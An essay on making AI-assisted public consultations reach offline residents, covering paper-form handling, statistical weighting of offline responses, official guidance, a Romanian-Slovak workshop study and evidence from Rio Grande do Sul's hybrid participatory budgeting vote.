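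AI translation makes help points more useful in multilingual cities. New York's 311 telephone line already offers interpretation in more than 175 languages, and the Mayor's Office has announced that the city's technology office will help agencies use translation apps. But translation doesn't explain how a consultation works. Gavrilut (2026) points out in *Civic technologies are on the rise. But is everyone being heard?* that some people see open disagreement with an authority as inappropriate or risky. A staff member can tell a newcomer that the council expects objections and that making one won't affect her housing application.

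A resident may soften a complaint about the council if a council employee is typing it for her, and the employee may tidy up what she says. Reading the text back to her before submitting it lets her correct any changes to her words. She may find it easier to complain with help from a library or community group worker.

### One paper form, from the library to the report

Suppose a council is consulting on street design. A retired Portuguese man with no internet connection takes a form from the library and writes in his own language that the green light is too short for him to cross with his walking frame.

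The librarian numbers the form and gives the participant a slip with the same number. When the library sends its forms to the council, it includes a count, which an officer compares with the number of scans. Staff repeat the count at every handover, so 50 forms in the box should become 50 scans, 50 transcripts and 50 entries in the final file. Counting takes less effort than any other check, and it catches forms that fall behind a cabinet or that software fails to open.

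Software then reads his handwriting and translates it. In Portugal, a walking frame is called an *andarilho*, which can also mean a wanderer, so the English version may make no sense. If the scan, the Portuguese text and the translation carry the same number, a colleague who reads Portuguese can correct the translation in a minute. Handwriting and smaller languages are more likely to cause errors, so staff should check these forms more often than typed English ones.

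Suppose a man answers a council consultation offline and his daughter answers online from the same address, and both complain about the same light. Duplicate-finding software flags the two contributions as possible duplicates. A staff member checks them, sees that they come from two people and keeps both. If the software could delete entries by itself, the council would lose one of them without knowing.

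The AI sense-making tool then correctly places his comment under "safer crossings", but a summary of the group may not mention the length of the green light. An officer can avoid missing such details by reading all the paper forms as well as the summary. At two minutes each, 50 forms take 100 minutes. A council can nearly always read all its paper comments, even if it may not be able to read 20,000 online ones.

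Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* proposes five standards for governments that use AI to listen to the public. Their reports should be faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, let readers trace findings back to the evidence, let people contest how they are represented, and connect what officials heard with what they decided. If a man asks on a paper form for more time at a traffic light, for example, the form's number lets readers trace a finding back to his comment. The council posts him the sentence that covers the comment, with a phone number for corrections. Officials later report that engineers will add four seconds to the light, or that they refused and why.

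Gordon (2026), in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, draws on nearly two decades of designing public meetings with local governments. In his experience, officials who have gathered people's views are not inclined to use them, because holding a meeting brings political power and analysing the results brings very little. AI makes the analysis easier, but it doesn't give officials a reason to act on it.

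An institution can make someone responsible for bringing public input into its decisions. Brazil's lower house enlisted 200 legislative advisers to help feed online contributions into lawmaking. A rapporteur, for example, would determine whether public input had made it into a bill's final text.

### How to merge 50 paper forms with 950 online responses

Suppose 20% of a city's residents are offline, but only 50 of the 1,000 contributions to a consultation come on paper. A proposal has 30% support online and 80% on paper. Counting every contribution equally gives 32.5% support, because 95% of the contributions are online.

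The city can correct for this by weighting contributions so that each group counts in proportion to its share of residents. Each contribution's weight is its group's share of residents divided by its group's share of contributions.

| | Online | Paper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of residents | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Contributions | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| In favour | 285 | 40 | 325 (32.5%) |
| Weight of each contribution | 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84 | 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 | |
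| In favour after weighting | 240 | 160 | 400 (40%) |

Weighted support is 40%, so the correction moves the result by 7.5 points. It also makes the result less precise, because a fifth of the answer now depends on 50 people. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted responses that would give about the same precision. The usual approximation is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights:

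1,000² / (950 × 0.84² + 50 × 4²) ≈ 680

The city's 1,000 contributions give roughly the precision of 680. This assumes that people in each group replied at random, which is almost never true in a consultation.

Weighting can't correct for who chose to reply. Suppose 30 of the 50 paper forms came from one lunch club whose organiser supports the proposal, and all 30 were in favour. Ten of the other 20 were in favour. If those 20 people are more typical of offline residents, offline support is 50%, not 80%, and the weighted total falls from 40% to 34%. Weighting multiplies the lunch club's views by four as if the club were a fair sample of everyone offline.

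The 950 online responses have the same problem, since they may come mostly from people who feel strongly. Also weighting by age or district would help only if the people who replied resembled those in the same group who didn't. A better remedy is to mail a random sample of residents a form and a stamped envelope, then phone or visit those who don't answer. This costs more but reduces the problem.

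The weights also depend on accurate records. Some people with a good connection prefer paper and could be miscounted as offline, so the form should ask whether the respondent uses the internet. The opposite error occurs at help points if a staff member types in an offline resident's comment and the platform records it as an ordinary online response, giving it a weight of 0.84 instead of 4.

A city should not weight a binding vote, because a paper ballot would then count nearly five times as much as an online one. Ideas don't need weights either, since the man with the walking frame has a good point whether he is one of 50 or one of 5,000. Weighting is useful only when officials want to estimate how many residents support something. Even then, readers learn more if the city publishes the 30% and the 80% beside the combined figure.

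The council should explain its method before it opens the consultation. Stempeck reports that people in San Pedro Garza García, Mexico, who were used to taking part in person worried that their views would count for less on a digital platform.

### What official guidance recommends, and what the law requires

The OECD recommends that governments provide an in-person or other non-digital alternative to all participatory processes and invest in the digital skills of both the public and civil servants. It gives the example of a Portuguese programme in which volunteers teach people to use the internet and email and to understand online privacy.

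The United Nations advises that online participation should complement older methods rather than replace them, and lists face-to-face meetings, paper, telephone calls and physical bulletin boards as methods that still matter. Stempeck's guide for People Powered and the UN Development Programme quotes this advice and adds some on AI. It suggests starting with uses that platforms have offered for years, such as translation, grouping comments by topic and summarising text. Staff should check samples of the summaries, tell participants where AI has translated something, and use some of the time that AI saves to keep checking it. People Powered's members have repeatedly said that automating people out of participatory democracy defeats its purpose.

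The OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* warns that a government might come to think simulated citizens could replace real ones. Companies already sell AI "personae" that imitate consumers for market research. The OECD accepts such simulations in very specific cases, such as representing future generations, but not as a substitute for consulting people.

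This advice is consistent, but it leaves open how much offline access is enough. A council could claim to meet the OECD's recommendation by holding a single meeting on a weekday afternoon.

These recommendations aren't binding, but some countries do have binding rules on offline access to public services. Spain's Law 39/2015 lets individuals choose whether to deal with public bodies electronically, except for groups that must do so. In France, the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, ruled in 2022 that the government could require online applications for residence permits only if it helped people who struggled and offered an alternative to those who still couldn't apply. Both rules concern official procedures such as applications, so they may not cover a consultation that a council holds by choice. An offline resident can therefore have a weaker right to comment on a street plan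 on paper than to apply for a permit that way.

### What people with few digital skills asked for

Researchers rarely consult the people this guidance is meant to protect about what they want. *Inclusive AI-Enhanced Civic Engagement* (2026) is an exception, drawing on workshops in Brașov, Romania, and Martin, Slovakia. Only about a third of Romanians and just over half of Slovaks have basic digital skills, which puts both countries near the bottom of the EU.

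The 39 participants were aged 18 to 82, and each had at least one disadvantage, such as a disability, low income, poor housing or membership of a minority. Twenty-six used the internet daily, 11 used it occasionally and two had never used it. After an introduction to AI, they read plain descriptions of possible features for a participation platform and said whether they would like each one, could not imagine it or did not want it.

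Almost all participants (97%) wanted security measures. Translation came next among the AI tools, at 87%, and 84% wanted a tool that puts text into simpler language. Filters for spam and phishing were about as popular. Participants were less keen on software that interprets what they write: 64% wanted automatic topic labels and 51% wanted sentiment analysis, which estimates whether a comment is positive or negative. Game-like features came last, at 48%. Participants liked AI that helped them read but were more doubtful about the kind councils use to sort comments.

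With 39 people, one answer shifts a result by more than 2 percentage points, so small differences mean little. Approval was probably higher because participants didn't try the features or hear about drawbacks such as data tracking. The survey covered what they wanted from an online platform, not whether they would rather talk to a person. Some may prefer that, since the researchers recruited them through municipal offices, trusted community organisations and word of mouth, and offered help filling in the application form.

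The researchers then showed the results to 13 experts in AI, design and ethics. The experts wanted every simplified or translated text to link to the original. They wanted chatbots to have neutral icons, not human-like ones, and to tell users that an answer may be wrong. They also suggested describing the tools as assistants that make mistakes, so that people don't blame themselves when something fails. This matters for people who already think they are bad with computers. At a help point, a helper sitting next to them can explain that the tool makes mistakes, which is probably more convincing than a notice on the screen.

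### Audrey Tang's case for reaching the right person

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, wants cities to use AI mainly to put residents in touch with the officials who can help them. In New York, Tang applied for a city identity card and later called 311 with a question about it (Tang, 2026, *AI to Amplify Civic Participation*). The representative was patient and quickly brought in a Mandarin interpreter. But the 311 system had no category for questions about the card, so the representative could not open a numbered case and could only forward the question as feedback, with a reply due in 14 business days. The card arrived early, but Tang never reached anyone who could have answered the question.

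Tang argues that a city's AI policy should start from this gap, with a tool that finds the worker responsible for a problem and connects the resident to that person. In the story, the service was polite and the interpretation worked, but the call failed because it could not reach the right desk. In a consultation, a similar tool could send the comment about the green light to the engineer who sets the timing, who could then phone the man. He would get an answer, and the engineer would learn which crossing he meant.

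Tang also wants cities to listen more systematically, and recommends tools such as Polis, which Taiwan used when ride-sharing rules divided the public. Polis users can agree with a statement, disagree or pass, but they can't reply to it, so they have a reason to write statements that others can accept. Tang criticises New York's Office of Mass Engagement, created in January 2026, for mainly rallying residents behind the mayor's priorities.

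The engineer's time is limited. If software makes it easy to reach her, more people will try, some of them using AI. A service with one engineer and 400 callers needs a second engineer or a queue. Chu (2026) similarly argues in *Between Hype and Reality* that a city government's progress with AI is limited by its workers and operations. Tang's proposal would therefore probably cost money at first. A phone call that settles a question might save several letters later, but one call to 311 isn't enough evidence of how often that happens.

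### Who gets the money that AI saves?

AI saved about 18 hours of staff time in the British government's first planning trial, enough for six three-hour sessions at a library help point, before subtracting the time staff need to check the results. The OECD also treats not using AI as a risk, because a government may drop a consultation that it lacks the resources to analyse. A small council with one planning officer might not hold a consultation at all without AI.

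But the hours may not go to the library. A finance department can just as easily record them as a saving and cut a post. The OECD warns that governments should not use greater efficiency as a reason to do less to engage citizens, particularly those affected by the digital divide. It also notes that public bodies without the skills to run AI tools often buy them from outside, which raises costs and can tie them to one supplier. Some of Stempeck's interviewees in poorer countries said that technical support at more than $100 an hour was unrealistic for them. These costs may leave little of the saving to allocate.

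The cost of hearing from one more person in an underrepresented group is a fairer measure of an in-person help point than the cost per comment. An officer who helps 12 people in a three-hour session spends 15 minutes on each contribution, while an online comment takes almost no staff time. Judged by cost per comment, the help point will always seem like the service to cut. But several of those 12 people might never have taken part otherwise, while the 500th comment from a well-connected district may add nothing new.

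Before buying the software, a council could promise in its budget that a fixed share of the hours AI saves, say half, will go to visits, phone calls and help points. Each year it could publish the hours saved and the hours spent on this contact. Residents who can't use the platform would then also benefit from the AI, and anyone could see whether the council kept its promise.

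## Do mixed online and offline designs reduce unequal participation?

The best-documented case of adding a digital channel to an offline one is participatory budgeting in the southern Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul. Residents vote on how to spend part of the state budget, and since 2004 they have been able to vote online as well as in person. None of the research on this vote involved AI, so it is evidence about hybrid designs in general. There is much less evidence about hybrid designs that use AI.

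### How the vote worked

In 2014 the state had 28 voting regions, each with its own ballot of 10 to 20 projects. Local assemblies suggested the projects and elected delegates, who finalized the ballot. Residents could then choose up to four projects, and the law required the government to spend the money as they decided.

Online and paper ballots were identical. Online voting ran around the clock for several days, while polling stations opened on a single day, often only from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. Of the 1,315,593 voters, 255,751 (19%) voted online.

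### Did online voting bring in new people?

Spada, Mellon and colleagues (2016) surveyed online voters after the 2012 vote for *Effects of the internet on participation*. More than 22,000 replied, and nearly two-thirds of them said they would not have voted without the online option, according to the World Bank's summary of the study, *Unusual suspects?* The researchers estimated that online voting had increased the number of voters by 8.2%, in a vote that about 15% of adults take part in.

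A World Bank (2017) evaluation of the 2014 vote repeated the exercise with 33,758 online voters. About 63% said they would probably not have voted without the online option, which implies around 160,000 extra voters. The evaluators call this a 12.2% increase, but that is the extra voters' share of everyone who voted. The increase over the 1.15 million who would have voted anyway is about 14%. The extra voters still made up less than 2% of the voting-age population.

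Both estimates rely on what people said they would have done. People usually overstate their willingness to vote, so the true gain could be larger. But voters who like the online option may exaggerate how much they need it, so the gain could also be smaller. Only 13% of online voters answered the 2014 survey.

The vote counts suggest that the website did not simply draw people away from polling stations. Legard and Goldfrank (2020), in *The Systemic Turn and Participatory Budgeting*, found that online votes rose by 88% between 2011 and 2014 while in-person votes rose by 6%. Municipalities with more online voters also had more in-person voters, even after controlling for population, distance from the state capital and other factors. This is a correlation, and the government's heavy campaigning for both kinds of voting in 2014 would have raised them together. Some people did switch, since 18%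 of online voters said they had voted in person the year before.

Officials can also push people from one channel to the other. Officials in the Médio Alto Uruguai region spent three years phasing out in-person voting, and by 2014 almost 99% of votes in Planalto, one of its towns, were cast online. In Parobé, where local leaders promoted the in-person vote, the figure was 0.5%.

Online voting probably adds more voters where existing ways of voting are inconvenient. Introducing it did not change turnout in the Swiss cantons of Geneva and Zurich, where people could already vote by post. In Rio Grande do Sul, by contrast, the evaluators sometimes struggled to find a polling station.

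### Who used each channel?

*Does Online Voting Change the Outcome?* (Mellon, Peixoto and Sjoberg, 2017) compared online and offline voters in and around the state capital, Porto Alegre. Fifty interviewers at polling stations approached the second person they saw finish voting, then repeated this after each interview. They interviewed 1,924 people, about 95% of those they approached. The comparison group was 4,947 people from the same area who had answered the online survey.

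Online voters had much more schooling than in-person voters. About 62% of them had a degree, compared with 21% of in-person voters, and only 2% had no more than a basic education, compared with 31%. Online voters were also younger and had higher incomes, although income made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for education, age and internet use. Women were the majority of both groups, making up 59% of in-person voters and 52% of online voters.

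An automated phone survey that dialled random numbers around the time of the vote gives a rough idea of whether online or in-person voters were more representative of the population, because it also reached people who had not voted. The last column of the table combines the two groups, weighted by their shares of the 2014 vote (81% in person and 19% online).

| Share of each group | Non-voters | In-person voters | Online voters | All voters combined |
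|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income under 1,500 reais a month | 67% | 75% | 55% | 71% |
| University degree | 18% | 14% | 25% | 16% |
| Women | 50% | 56% | 47% | 54% |
| Aged 16 to 29 | 33% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Uses the internet daily | 50% | 43% | 67% | 48% |

In-person voters were poorer and less educated than non-voters, while online voters were richer and more educated. On every row, the combined group of voters is closer to the non-voters than in-person voters are, though for age the difference is tiny. If these figures are right, online voting made the electorate more typical of the state by adding richer, more educated people to a poorer, less educated group.

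The figures are weak, however. Only about 5% of the people called started the survey, and the online column is based on at most 163 people. The respondents were also younger and more educated than the population. The World Bank evaluators thought the sample was too skewed to use for anything except measuring how many people knew about the vote. Comparisons between groups within the survey are probably more reliable than any single figure, since the same skew affects every group.

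A more representative electorate may still disadvantage some residents. Participatory budgeting began in Brazil partly to give poor people more say than they get elsewhere. One state official, Tarson Núñez, told the evaluators that treating everyone equally would again put the poor at a disadvantage. By that standard, an in-person vote that over-represents poorer residents serves its purpose, and adding 256,000 mostly better-off voters makes it less effective. The evaluators found that the state had never clearly said whether it wanted a representative electorate or more influence for the poor.

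### Did online and in-person voters choose different projects?

On the whole, online and in-person voters favored the same projects. Mellon and colleagues used the official counts of about 5.7 million in-person votes and 1.3 million online votes, with each person able to cast several. For each of 440 projects, they calculated its share of the region's online vote and its share of the in-person vote. The in-person share explained 84% of the variation in the online share. The official counts are much stronger evidence than the surveys because they don't rely on anyone's memory or honesty.

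The researchers also checked whether online voting was biased against the poor. They classed 44 of the projects as clearly redistributive, such as low-income housing and job creation. These did 0.14 percentage points worse online than their in-person support would predict, with a margin of error from about 1.2 points worse to 0.9 points better. That range is wide relative to the roughly 6% of the vote that a typical project got on a ballot of around 16, so the study could have missed a modest bias.

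The World Bank's statewide totals seem to contradict Mellon and colleagues' result, but their result is the better guide because they compared votes within regions. In the statewide totals, rural development received 28% of online votes and 9% of in-person votes, and public safety received 6% and 18%. Online voting was far more common in some regions than in others, and each region had its own ballot, so these totals could differ even if online and in-person voters in the same region voted alike.

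Similar votes can still produce different winners when a contest is close. The World Bank found that online and in-person voters had the same first choice in 18 of the 28 regions. In eight others the first choices differed, but the in-person choice won anyway because it had more votes. In the remaining two, online votes changed the result:

- In Hortênsias, eight vehicles for the police and fire brigade beat a programme for family farm businesses.
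- In Fronteira Oeste, a regional hospital beat vehicles and equipment for eight separate hospitals.

Neither change clearly favoured the rich. A regional hospital might serve poor patients better than eight small purchases, or it might be too far away for them to reach.

Mellon and colleagues think the most likely reason for the similarity is that most voters knew very little about the projects. Both groups favoured projects with longer descriptions and projects near the top of the ballot. Moving a project from first place to twentieth lowered its support by about 1.5 percentage points. If people choose partly by position on the page, their choices are less likely to reflect their income and schooling. The researchers warn that the result may not apply to ordinary elections, where voters know more and follow parties.

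Mixed online and offline designs don't always reduce unequal participation in participatory budgeting. Legard and Goldfrank cite a case in Brazil in which middle-class online participants overturned the priorities of poorer people who had attended in person, which led to protests. In Italy, younger online voters reversed the choices of older people who had voted in person, and the city suspended the process.

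### Who wrote the ballot, and where did the money go?

Online and in-person voters made similar choices, but a much smaller group of people had decided the options at budget assemblies. About 88% of online voters and the same share of in-person voters had not attended any of these assemblies.

That group had changed a great deal since the state first ran participatory budgeting, between 1999 and 2002, when people voted at the assemblies. Legard and Goldfrank compared surveys of delegates in the same five regions in 2002 and 2014.

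| Delegates | 2002 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary education or less | 50% | 18% |
| Public-sector workers | 31% | 65% |
| Women | 41% | 33% |
| Median age | 38 | 44 |

By 2014 many delegates came to win money for their own school, hospital or police station. Trade unions and farm workers' movements, which had once mobilised poorer residents, mostly took their demands elsewhere. One reason was that the vote controlled about 0.4% of state revenue, down from 4.1%. Another was that the government had opened dozens of other councils and forums, and a small union could not send someone to all of them.

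Legard and Goldfrank don't blame online voting for this, and nothing in their data suggests they should. But their result shows that turnout alone can mislead organisers. The final vote became easier to take part in and drew many more people, while the group that decided what people could vote on became more privileged.

The spending rules offered some protection. The state divided the money between regions using a development index that favoured poorer ones, and guaranteed extra funds to the poorest municipalities regardless of turnout. Better-off online voters could therefore change which project won within a region but could do little to move money to richer parts of the state. Apart from the guaranteed funds, municipalities with higher turnout did get more, which rewarded places that were good at collecting votes.

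The rules were designed to help the poor, but there is much less evidence on whether poor residents ended up better off. The World Bank evaluators wrote that it was unclear whether the spending reached poorer areas, and they could not readily find public data on which projects the state had carried out.

### What did offline outreach contribute?

Polling-station staff included police officers, other public employees and volunteers. As well as handing out ballots, they stopped passers-by in busy places such as shopping centres and health centres, explained the vote and persuaded them to take part. Of 16 interviewers who answered a follow-up questionnaire, 12 said that most or all of the voters they saw had not known about the vote until staff approached them.

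This probably explains why in-person voters were poorer than non-voters, which is unusual in political participation. The people who had to take the first step online were the ones who already knew and cared. In the phone survey, 78% of non-voters said they had not heard of the vote at all. (Mellon and colleagues give the same 77.6% for in-person voters who were unaware of the online option, but this looks like a slip, since the World Bank puts that figure at 21.5%.)

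Personal contact also gave staff a chance to influence people. At some police-run stations, the evaluators saw staff telling voters which boxes to tick or filling in ballots themselves. Four of the 16 interviewers reported attempts to sway voters. A fire officer told Legard and Goldfrank that his brigade took its trucks out to win votes, and that people who didn't understand the ballot would vote if a firefighter talked to them. Such staff reach people a website misses, but a city that copies this design should not let them collect votes for their own budgets.

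The state also sent vans with internet-connected computers to several municipalities, which is the closest it came to lending people devices. Officials counted votes from public computer stations as online votes, so the totals can't show whether the vans reached people who had no internet connection of their own.

Nobody compared similar towns with and without street staff or vans, so none of this was an experiment. The invitation experiment in the German cycling consultations remains the stronger evidence that offline contact changes who takes part online, though it tested only a letter. Evidence on more intensive help, such as the staff in Santiago's park or the Belgian consultants' phone calls, mostly consists of organisers' own accounts, which have no comparison group to show how many people would have managed without the help.

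### Brazil's national plan

In 2023 the Brazilian government invited the public to help set national priorities for the next four years through the Brasil Participativo platform. More than 4 million people opened it and about 1.5 million took part, according to People Powered's *Bridging the Digital Divide*, which describes the process as probably the largest of its kind in the world. By this count, over 60% of those who opened the platform didn't take part.

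As part of a Brazilian research programme, Luiza Jardim of People Powered studied who took part in the process. Women voted more, but men proposed more ideas. Younger people mostly voted, while older participants shaped more of the proposals. A similar difference between men and women on Change.org mattered less than expected because signers chose which petitions won. The same could be true here, but only if votes decided which proposals the government adopted. Jardim also found that digital exclusion limited the reach of the process, particularly among people on lower incomes, and that users could vote on each other's ideas but not discuss them.

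Her nine recommendations cover different stages of participation. To reach people who are not taking part, she suggests computers at public assemblies, community workshops where residents can develop proposals together, and Wi-Fi points with printed instructions in libraries and schools. She also wants the government to accept contributions through WhatsApp or Telegram and to design its publicity with the communities it wants to reach. On the platform itself, she recommends comments and discussion, and AI that detects duplicate proposals so that the people who wrote them can work together. After the vote, ministries should make better use of what the public said. She also recommends that the government collect participants' demographic details throughout, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the other measures have worked.

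Evidence from Rio Grande do Sul supports some of these measures. Staff there seem to have reached poorer residents by going where people already were, so workshops and access points are reasonable to try. Wi-Fi in a library is a weaker form of this approach because residents still have to know about the consultation and go there. Only 6% of in-person voters in Porto Alegre voted in person mainly because of a lack of access. Far more people there did not take part because nobody had told them about the vote.

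The recommendations, including the one about AI, come from a study of what went wrong, and the government has not tested them against the original process. Merging duplicate proposals could help people with little support, because ten similar proposals from ten villages might all fail where one joint proposal would succeed. It could also hide local differences, such as one village needing a boat instead of a bus.

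### Does AI make a hybrid process more equal?

No study appears to have compared an AI-supported hybrid process with the same process without AI, although organisers have begun to combine AI with hybrid designs. The city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, used AI in its 2025 consultation "What Could BG Be?", village assemblies in India have tried AI-written minutes, and some organisers record small-group conversations and analyse them with AI. To show an effect on inequality, such projects would need a point of comparison and data on who took part, not just the number of people or comments they handled.

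The closest experiment is the Finnish comparison of in-person, human-moderated and automated discussions. Each person used only one format, so the experiment doesn't test how attendance changes when a city offers several at once. Participation was higher with Bogotá's chatbot, but nobody has separated the effect of the AI from the effect of moving to WhatsApp.

Some of the results from Rio Grande do Sul probably also apply to platforms with AI tools. A rule that reserves money for poorer regions works the same way whether residents write their proposals by hand or with a chatbot. Street staff would be just as useful, and AI translation might let them approach people whose language they don't speak.

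The finding that online and in-person voters chose the same things is harder to apply to comments, because it concerns ballots. Comments also have to be transcribed, translated and summarized, and a paper form in a minority language goes through more of these steps than an English comment typed into a website. AI could therefore add inequality between online and offline channels at a stage that the Brazilian vote didn't have.

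AI might help most with writing the ballot, the stage where Rio Grande do Sul did worst. The delegates who wrote it were increasingly public employees who knew how to prepare a proposal and bargain for it. A drafting assistant could give a farm worker some of that skill, but not the free afternoons that the meetings required or a hospital's ability to persuade its patients to vote for its project. Schools and hospitals could also use the assistant.

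A state with hundreds of municipalities could test AI help with drafting and translation at little extra cost. All the municipalities would keep the same ballot, website, polling stations and street staff, and a lottery would decide which half also got the AI help. The most useful comparison would be who got a project onto the ballot. To learn who gained, researchers would have to check a few years later which projects the state had built. The World Bank's evaluators could not find that information.
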